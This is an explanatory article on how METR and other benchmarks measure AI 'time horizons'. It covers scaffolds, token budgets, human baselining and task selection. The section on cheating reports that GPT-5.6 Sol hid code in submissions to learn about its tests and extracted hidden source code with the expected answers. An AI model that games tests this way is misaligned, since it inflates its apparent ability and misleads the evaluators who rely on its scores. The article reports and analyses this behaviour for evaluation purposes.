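A time horizon measures the performance of a model with a particular scaffold. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of effort into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so METR's simpler scaffolds might put the companies' models at a disadvantage. To test this, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 with both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 with both Triframe and Codex.

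The developers' scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. In resampled versions of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This may be because companies design these products for programmers who check on the work and answer questions, while METR's tasks have no user. In the records of the runs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering to do more. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan for one task, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of going back. Another task limited the number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of them through an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from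 them.

METR adapted both products to its own system and thought that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. It also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice GPT-5's time horizon.

A badly matched scaffold can lower a model's measured time horizon more than a well-matched one can raise it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, its usual scaffold gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, while the Codex scaffold gave less than an hour. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tasks were not identical, but the gap is large. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so METR chooses the scaffold separately for each model.

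The software that hosts the tasks can also affect the measured time horizon. When METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. According to METR, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this may be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR suspected that differences in scaffolding and prompts were the cause. On the new task suite, changing the system made hardly any difference for the three models METR tested.

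### How much does the token budget matter?

An agent that runs out of tokens fails tasks that it might have finished with more. METR's token budgets have varied between models. In the scaffold comparison, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million, because OpenAI's interface for that model didn't let the scaffold request several possible actions at once, so each action used more tokens.

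METR can test whether a token budget is large enough without rerunning any tasks. It picks a smaller budget, counts every run that hadn't finished within it as a failure, and recalculates the time horizon. Repeating this for many budgets shows how the time horizon grows with the number of tokens. If the time horizon levels off well before the actual budget is reached, a larger budget would probably add little. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

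Some models show a small jump at the end, because the scaffold reminds them to submit when they are about to run out of tokens. This jump can be a sign that an agent was still working and submitted what it had. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens, so METR measured the model again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

So the token budget made little difference for the models of late 2025, but it could matter more for later ones. A model that can make progress on a task for several days needs more tokens to do so, and an evaluator that doesn't raise the limit will underestimate what the model can do.

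### Does cheating count as failure?

METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR normally treats these runs as failures. For most of 2025, this had a fairly small effect. If METR had accepted the scores from these runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was still well within the confidence interval.

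GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with ReAct. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

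| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimates vary this much partly because a strong model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, so a few long ones determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model cheats on those, the estimate depends largely on how the cheating runs are scored. When they are counted as successes, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the range in which METR considers its suite reliable.

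Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a hacked run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task without hacking, when it may just have found an easier way to pass. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data hardly limit how high the time horizon could be.

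How best to count a hacked run depends on what the estimate is for. To a company that wants finished software, a hacked run is a failure, because a program that only passes the tests is of no use. METR mainly wants to know whether a model is capable of something dangerous. For that purpose, the standard rule of counting hacked runs as failures may give too low an estimate, since a model that cheated on a task might be able to complete it without cheating.

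METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

Reviewers can also rescore only the cheating they notice, so any hack they miss still counts as a success. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different time horizons for the same model, with the same tasks and scoring rule, because one evaluator's instructions explained more clearly what was not allowed.

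Mistakes in the tasks can push the estimate the other way. METR read through failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks had ambiguous instructions and others required tools the agent didn't have. Removing seven of these tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main estimate. It had looked for faults only in tasks that the model failed, and removing only those was bound to make the model look better. GPT-5's time horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

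## How do you find out how long a task takes a human?

For most tasks, METR pays people to do the work and times them. Every AI's time horizon depends on these timings, so if they were all twice as long as they should be, the time horizons would be too.

### How baselining works

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to give them tasks that suit their skills. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and pays bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than other contractors. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and throws out attempts with problems such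 as the use of forbidden AI tools.

Two parts of the original suite needed different rules. On the RE-Bench research problems, baseliners tried to get the best score they could in eight hours, with no set target. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that METR then used as pass marks. METR's own staff did the baselines for the software atomic actions. The usual setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt, which is longer than some of these tasks take, so the staff used a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

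On longer tasks, the measured time includes more than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. AI agents have less to look up, so this time probably adds little to a task's difficulty for them.

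### From several attempts to one number

METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of the two times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

The geometric mean suits these data because baseliners' times differ by multiples, so one person may take three times as long as another on either a ten-minute task or a five-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve, and that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average. METR estimates that using ordinary averages instead would make the human times about 25% longer.

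Few people attempt each task, so chance plays a large part in its rating. In March 2026, METR used the tasks with several successful attempts to estimate how much people vary. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, meaning the geometric mean of the times many baseliners would take. With only one baseliner, a two-hour task could easily be rated at 40 minutes or six hours. Under METR's statistical model, the factor falls to about 2 with two attempts and about 1.6 with four. The 2025 study averaged fewer than four successful attempts per HCAST task that anyone had completed under timed conditions.

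Random errors like these have little effect on the long-run trend. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times varied, their forecasts hardly changed. But random errors can bias the results for the strongest models. The tasks with the longest ratings are likely to include many that got a slow baseliner or too high an estimate, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to include many who got lucky. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks are shorter than their ratings, which would make the best models' 50% time horizons too long.

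To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the time horizons moved, and projected the relationship back to zero error. This suggested that accurate ratings would lower the 50% time horizons of the leading models of early 2026 by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The 80% time horizons would perhaps rise by about 20%, because they are especially sensitive to hard tasks whose lengths are underestimated. Failures on those tasks pull the success curve down where it should be close to 100%.

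### What happens to failed attempts

Baseliners often fail. In the 2025 study, METR used 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks. The rest failed or were disqualified for other problems, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%.

METR leaves failed attempts out of its ratings, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The bonuses also gave people a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task, since they could expect to earn more on another one. Estimating how the chance of success on each task grows with time would have required many more attempts.

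But dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after five. METR would rate the task at three hours. An alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. It would treat each five-hour failure as evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. METR acknowledges that this would lengthen its ratings, and therefore the time horizons of AI systems.

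ErnestScribbler estimated this bias in the reanalysis of METR's data posted on 29 November 2026. Taking failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. How much of that increase is justified depends on why people failed. If someone abandoned a task because it was clearly going to take days, the task's time rating should go up. If the person was a security specialist who had never trained a neural network, the failure is weak evidence of how long a suitable expert would need.

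This correction is about as large as METR's 30% correction for random error and goes in the opposite direction. Making only one of the two corrections could leave an estimate further from the truth than making neither.

### Skilled people who don't know the project

METR's baseliners are probably better than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter, though Kwa and colleagues don't say by how much. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. But baseliners have never seen the code before, and they don't know which bugs have come up in the past or what its owners care about.

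Kwa and colleagues measured the cost of being a stranger on some of METR's own work. They took real issues from a repository of METR's code and compared the time its maintainers needed with the time outside contractors needed. Maintainers then scored the contractors' work as they would any proposed change to the code. A score of 1 meant that they could accept it as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first. Four issues had times for both groups:

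| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 times |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 times |
| One half of a two-part issue (the contractor did a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 times |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 times |

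The contractors were between 5 and 18 times slower than the code's maintainers, and in one case their work still wasn't ready to use. Some of the delay came from unfamiliar tools and methods. One question that came up was what bootstrapping is, which any maintainer would know.

The researchers also gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models knew the tools and methods but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model managed it in about 30 attempts. The models had time horizons between about 9 and 39 minutes, so failing every time would be surprising on a five-minute task but not on a 93-minute one.

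This is the main evidence for reading a time horizon as the work of a new hire or freelancer. If the ratios in the table held generally, a maintainer would do two hours of a contractor's work in 6 to 22 minutes. But there are only four pairs of times, all from one repository. The difference is probably smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which METR designs to need little background knowledge. Even there, METR believes its time ratings are longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their usual job.

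### Tasks that nobody has timed

In the 2025 study, 21 tasks had no usable human time, so the researchers estimated how long each would take. METR relied more on estimates as it added longer tasks. Of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first suite, six had measured times. After METR expanded the suite in January 2026, it had 31 such tasks, and only five had measured times. Newsroom America describes the tasks that METR added in November 2026 as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, so many of the new tasks may not have measured times either.

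The main obstacle is cost. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, called both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". A commenter discussing the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. Longer tasks cost more to time. Two successful attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the 2025 study. At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues use to compare the costs of humans and AI, they would cost about $460,000. If half of all attempts failed, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the cost would double.

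When there is no successful baseline, METR researchers estimate the time themselves, sometimes after asking an expert. They can consult times from similar tasks, or from trial runs that checked whether the task worked but didn't follow strict baseline conditions. METR tested such estimates on tasks for which it later got successful baselines. About 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, only a little worse than a single baseliner's factor of three. But the test could only include tasks that a baseliner had completed, so it is weaker evidence about the long tasks that nobody finished, where METR relies on estimates most.

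The error in estimates can also vary with task length. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each of its software repairs would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, whereas the researchers had converted the estimate into a single figure of about 4 minutes. Two repairs estimated at one to four hours both took between two and three hours, close to the expected two hours.

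Errors like these make progress look faster than it is. Weak models mostly succeed on the easy repairs, so rating those repairs as too short lowers the models' time horizons. Stronger models also succeed on longer repairs, which have more accurate ratings, so the errors lower their time horizons less. On SWE-bench Verified, time horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the inaccurate ratings may explain part of the difference.

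Similarly, METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of its long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* checked the effect of METR's estimates. The contributor worried that contractors had a financial incentive to exaggerate, and reran the 2025 analysis without any of the estimated tasks. The trend hardly changed, and still pointed to AI doing month-long tasks before 2030. METR's estimates may have been good, or they may have mattered little because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI had succeeded on them. If a model has almost no chance on a task, rating it at 20 hours instead of 10 barely changes the curve. That reassurance doesn't extend to the models of 2026, which succeed on many long tasks.

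### Asking language models to guess

Language models can estimate very cheaply how long a task takes a human. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used such estimates for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, because there was no money to pay people. One of the 17 tasks is to train a program to recognize which of five shapes is hidden among 512 scattered points.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each predicted how long a median AI researcher, working without AI help, would take to reach each of five scores on each task. They received detailed descriptions of the task and the working conditions, and examples of AI-written code with its scores. Their predictions still differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

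The benchmark's creator had also predicted times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers. The creator's predictions were about a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. The creator was fairly sure that the models overestimated the time needed for the highest scores, at least on those three tasks. Some of the models' predictions ran to weeks or months, and a person with that much time could find a clever way around the problem, such as labeling the data by hand.

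With the models' predictions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 38 hours. Rescaling to match the creator's own predictions made all the time horizons 3 to 8 times shorter, but the doubling time only changed from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The shorter figures were close to METR's, which the creator thought was probably a coincidence. Nobody has timed a person on any of these tasks, so we can't tell which set of predictions is better.

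### How much do the errors matter?

Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, but an error that affects every task in the same direction matters much more. ErnestScribbler found that such an error, if it were as large as the typical spread between people, would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This could happen if, for example, METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or slow compared with the workers someone had in mind. GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes on the January 2026 suite could then be anything from about an hour and a half to just over eight hours.

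The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR points out that the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would have to be very large to change the trend much.

One such error would arise if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, which seems plausible because METR tries to match people with suitable tasks. Suppose the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the four-minute ones. The weaker group would need 16 hours for the long tasks. Going from a four-minute to an eight-hour time horizon takes about seven doublings, but if the weaker group had timed every task, the same progress would count as about eight. The true doubling time would then be about an eighth shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error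 without data on which baseliners did which tasks, and has asked METR to provide it.

### Can people have a time horizon?

Baseliners also succeed on some tasks and fail on others, so their time horizon can be calculated the same way as an AI's. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected their 50% time horizon to be around eight hours, but it was about an hour and a half.

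By that standard, o3 was already ahead of the baseliners in April 2025, with a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues did not draw that conclusion because they considered the human figure artificially low. Many people seemed to have failed only because the payment scheme encouraged them to move on to better-paid tasks, an incentive that AI agents don't have.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same human data to measure the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than the baseliners. It argues that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so requiring a 50% success rate at every length may hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. On this measure, time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period. The author expected AI to match the baseliners at all lengths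 in roughly 2026 or 2027.

The new measure is the point where the AI's logistic curve crosses the human one. Setting the two formulas equal gives

*t = h₁ × (h₂ / h₁)^(β₂ / (β₂ − β₁))*

where h₁ and β₁ are the human time horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are the AI's. Suppose people have a 90-minute time horizon and an AI has a three-hour one with a slope of 0.6. If the human slope is 0.4, the curves cross at 12 hours. If it is 0.5, they cross at 96 hours, and if it is 0.55, at more than 6,000 hours. As the two slopes get closer, the result grows without limit, so a small error in the human data can change it enormously.

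In the discussion of another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's creator agreed that its estimates were quite sensitive to the baselines and that METR needed better ones. A stronger human baseline had less effect on the expected date of human-level performance, moving it from early to late 2026. That date still depends on how often METR's contractors chose to give up.

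## Which tasks can stand for real work?

Even with perfect timings, a time horizon describes how an AI performs on one collection of tasks, and another collection can give a very different result. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, partly because the models were bad at making out what was on the screen. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Measuring what AI can do at work in general requires deciding which tasks count as work and how much weight to give each one.

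### Why nobody can take a random sample

If researchers could pick tasks at random from the whole economy, an AI's success rate on a few hundred would be a good estimate of its success rate on all of them. With 240 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

No complete list of human work exists to sample from. Employment statistics count jobs, and O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, describes the typical duties of each occupation in general terms. Neither contains actual pieces of work, with the files and background knowledge needed to do them, and employers keep most of that material private. Even with a complete list, researchers would have to choose between sampling tasks and sampling hours of work. If a programmer spends most of a day fixing one bug and also answers twenty emails, a random sample of her tasks would be mostly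 emails, while a random sample of her hours would be mostly bug fixing.

Benchmark designers therefore pick tasks by hand, which supports narrower conclusions. A hand-picked suite can show that an AI can do these particular tasks, and that one model does them better than another. But the overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks and 10% of everything else. It would succeed 73% of the time on a suite that is nine-tenths software, but only 17% of the time in an economy where software makes up a tenth of the work.

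Anyone who knew the true proportions could correct for this by giving the software tasks less weight. But the software tasks in the suite would probably still not be typical of software work, because designers prefer tasks that are easy to package and mark.

The mix of tasks can also affect the measured rate of progress. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is within the old one's margin of error, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had added them without a strict selection rule.

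### How METR chose its tasks

Rein gave AXRP several reasons for METR's focus on software. METR worries most about AI that could speed up AI research or attack computer systems, so it wants to measure those abilities directly. Code is also much easier to grade automatically than fiction. The third reason is that AI developers concentrate on software, though Rein admitted that this could make AI look better at other work than it is. He thought that if the developers' training methods are general, extending them to other fields may mostly take commercial effort.

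Kwa and colleagues took 46 families of tasks from HCAST, their largest source. HCAST's designers wanted tasks that call for economically useful skills and that someone with a few years' experience could finish, whereas many benchmark designers make their questions as hard as possible. The instructions are between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, and often come with some code or data to start from. An agent can do every task by typing commands and editing text, and a program scores the result from 0 to 1. To make sure each task was possible, METR had a person complete it at least once, though not always under timed conditions.

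The seven RE-Bench problems are more open-ended. In one, someone has scrambled a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, and the test taker has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible. The software atomic actions are at the other extreme, with only one step each. The researchers wrote 71 and dropped five that more than one baseliner got wrong.

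Together, these sources cover some task lengths much better than others. They include few tasks that take between 15 seconds and four minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the original suite that take between one and four hours. The leading models' time horizons passed through that range during 2025, so estimates of the year's progress depended heavily on those 14 tasks.

METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in a year or two, so the suite's contents depend partly on what AI does badly when the tasks are built. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that some bias may remain.

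Kwa and colleagues describe what the suite leaves out. Its tasks need little context, the inside knowledge that made METR's own maintainers so much faster than its contractors. No task requires a mouse or involves working with or against other people or AI agents. A single mistake has severe consequences in very few of them, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. Because a program scores the results, the tasks also require less judgment about what would make a result good.

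Automatic scoring can also lead a benchmark to overestimate real-world performance. If a program can mark a task, AI companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at this kind of work. In January 2026 comments on its own method, METR pointed out that an automatically scored benchmark could avoid this overestimate only if its tasks were more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard to achieve.

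### Do messier tasks give a different picture?

To see how much these omissions matter, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks in their suite on 16 "messiness factors", features they expected to be more common in real work and to make tasks harder for AI. Examples are a limited resource that the agent can use up, an opponent that exploits mistakes, a scoring rule that the instructions don't fully explain, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher decided which factors applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and a task's messiness score was the number that applied.

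The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, so a task with eight factors would have a success rate about 40 points lower than an equally long task with three. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

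The cleaner and messier halves of the suite improved at similar rates, however. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier half was leveling off.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of messiness on the models of the time, because the researchers chose factors they expected those models to struggle with. That choice also makes the scores less useful for later models. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and few short tasks are very messy, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate. The most important weakness is that no task in the suite scores above 8 for messiness, so the results can't show how fast AI is improving at work that would score 12.

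It is also hard to guess what will make a task harder for AI. In one HCAST task, the test taker has to find a fact in a collection of documents. The researchers made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. Human baseliners took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

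### The argument against METR's tasks

In Transformer, the writer Nathan Witkin uses METR's own list of omissions to argue that its graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He thinks results on the messier half of the tasks should have been the main result, because those tasks are closer to real work, and he reports that no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. The rate is low partly because the messier tasks tend to be longer. The 30% ceiling also can't apply to the shorter messy tasks in Kwa and colleagues' results, where success rates rose by 40 percentage points and so must have reached at least 40%.

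Witkin also argues that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are probably in the models' training data. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in METR's suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Memorized answers would raise a model's score on some tasks and not others, so they could distort the trend as well as individual time horizons.

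METR found the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts, so they were not a random sample either. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people would have earned more by working slowly.

METR did not comment on the article before publication, but one of the 2025 paper's main authors answered similar criticisms in January 2026. He agreed that the tasks are cleaner than real work and need less context, and that many people draw conclusions from the graph that the evidence doesn't support. He described task design as a compromise between realism, variety, and the costs of building and running the tests. He still stood by the two results he considered most important, the long-run growth rate and the date at which it would lead to month-long time horizons. Rein points out that in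 METR's rougher estimates for question-answering and computer-use benchmarks, time horizons grew at about the same rate as in software, even where they were far shorter. Growth in self-driving was slower.

The messiness results support METR's position for moderately messy software tasks, where progress was about as fast as on clean ones. It is therefore hard to accept Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark should be abandoned. His criticism is stronger for jobs as a whole, because most jobs involve other people, accumulated context and shifting goals, and the suite contains no tasks with these features.

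### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to sampling the economy. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose about five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. GPT-4o judged whether the work was digital from the duties listed in O*NET. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

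Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then created tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote for a customer. An average of five people reviewed each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has released 220 of them.

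This procedure selects occupations by a fixed rule, but the tasks come from what the professionals chose to submit. It also gives every occupation the same number of tasks, regardless of how many people work in it. An average GDPval score is therefore not an estimate of the share of digital work that AI can do.

The 220 public tasks take professionals a median of 5 hours. The average is about 7 or about 9.5 hours, depending on which of Patwardhan and colleagues' calculations one uses. The professionals reported these times themselves, and other experts in the occupation checked them. The longest task in the full set takes 605 hours.

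Experts in the same occupation grade an AI's work by comparing it with the professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The experts may still be able to tell, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two experts agree on the better version 71% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on the grader's taste.

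Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original GDPval tests, where graders judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had risen to 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) by February 2026, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. Official results have since become scarcer. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!* But GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, so its scores don't show how close the models are to professionals.

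Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Even so, checking takes up most of the time that AI saves. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes per task on average. But an expert took 109 minutes to review its work, and GPT-5 won outright only 39% of the time. If the expert does the task from scratch whenever GPT-5 doesn't win, the average time is

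*4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes*

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. This may be too pessimistic, since some of the losing work was usable.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose win rates as their main measure because win rates have no fixed ceiling. Once models outperform the human professionals, stronger models can replace the professionals as the baseline. Win rates fell as tasks got longer, as a time horizon requires, but converting them into a time horizon would be awkward. METR's method requires a fixed pass mark, whereas a win in GDPval depends on how well the professional did. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win about half the comparisons at every task length, so there would be no particular length at which its success rate fell to 50%.

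### The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that somebody has already paid for. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork for an average of $41 each, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. After checking about 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240. One project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Others involve architecture, audio production or data analysis.

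The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, which is similar to a random sample of Upwork jobs. The types of work are less representative. The researchers excluded jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham note that it leans toward multimedia, where models are weaker than they are with text.

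Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but only about 2.5% of projects pass, and two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions get harder.

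In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The median project here is 11.5 hours long, and GPT-5's curve on METR's original suite implies about a 21% chance of success on a task of that length. The gap shows how little we can infer about other kinds of work from a time horizon for software, although part of the gap was due to the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed.

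Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions explain some of the improvement but can't explain most of it. By the time of the Fable 5 result, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already been tested with a much longer time limit and more software, and it scored only about 4%.

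The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from these results because success didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The models couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. METR's formula only works if success falls as projects get longer. If a model succeeds at about 16% of projects whatever their length, there is no length at which it has a 50% chance. The organization thought this might change as models improve, and its analysis predates the 41.3% result.

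### Realism, grading, secrecy and cost

| | METR's 2025 suite | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly written for testing AI | Professionals' own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Number of tasks | 170 | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Human time | 1 second to 30 hours | Median 5 hours (public tasks) | Median 11.5 hours |
| Grading | Program | Blind comparison by experts | Majority of three evaluators |
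| Main result | Time horizon | Share of wins and ties | Share of acceptable projects |

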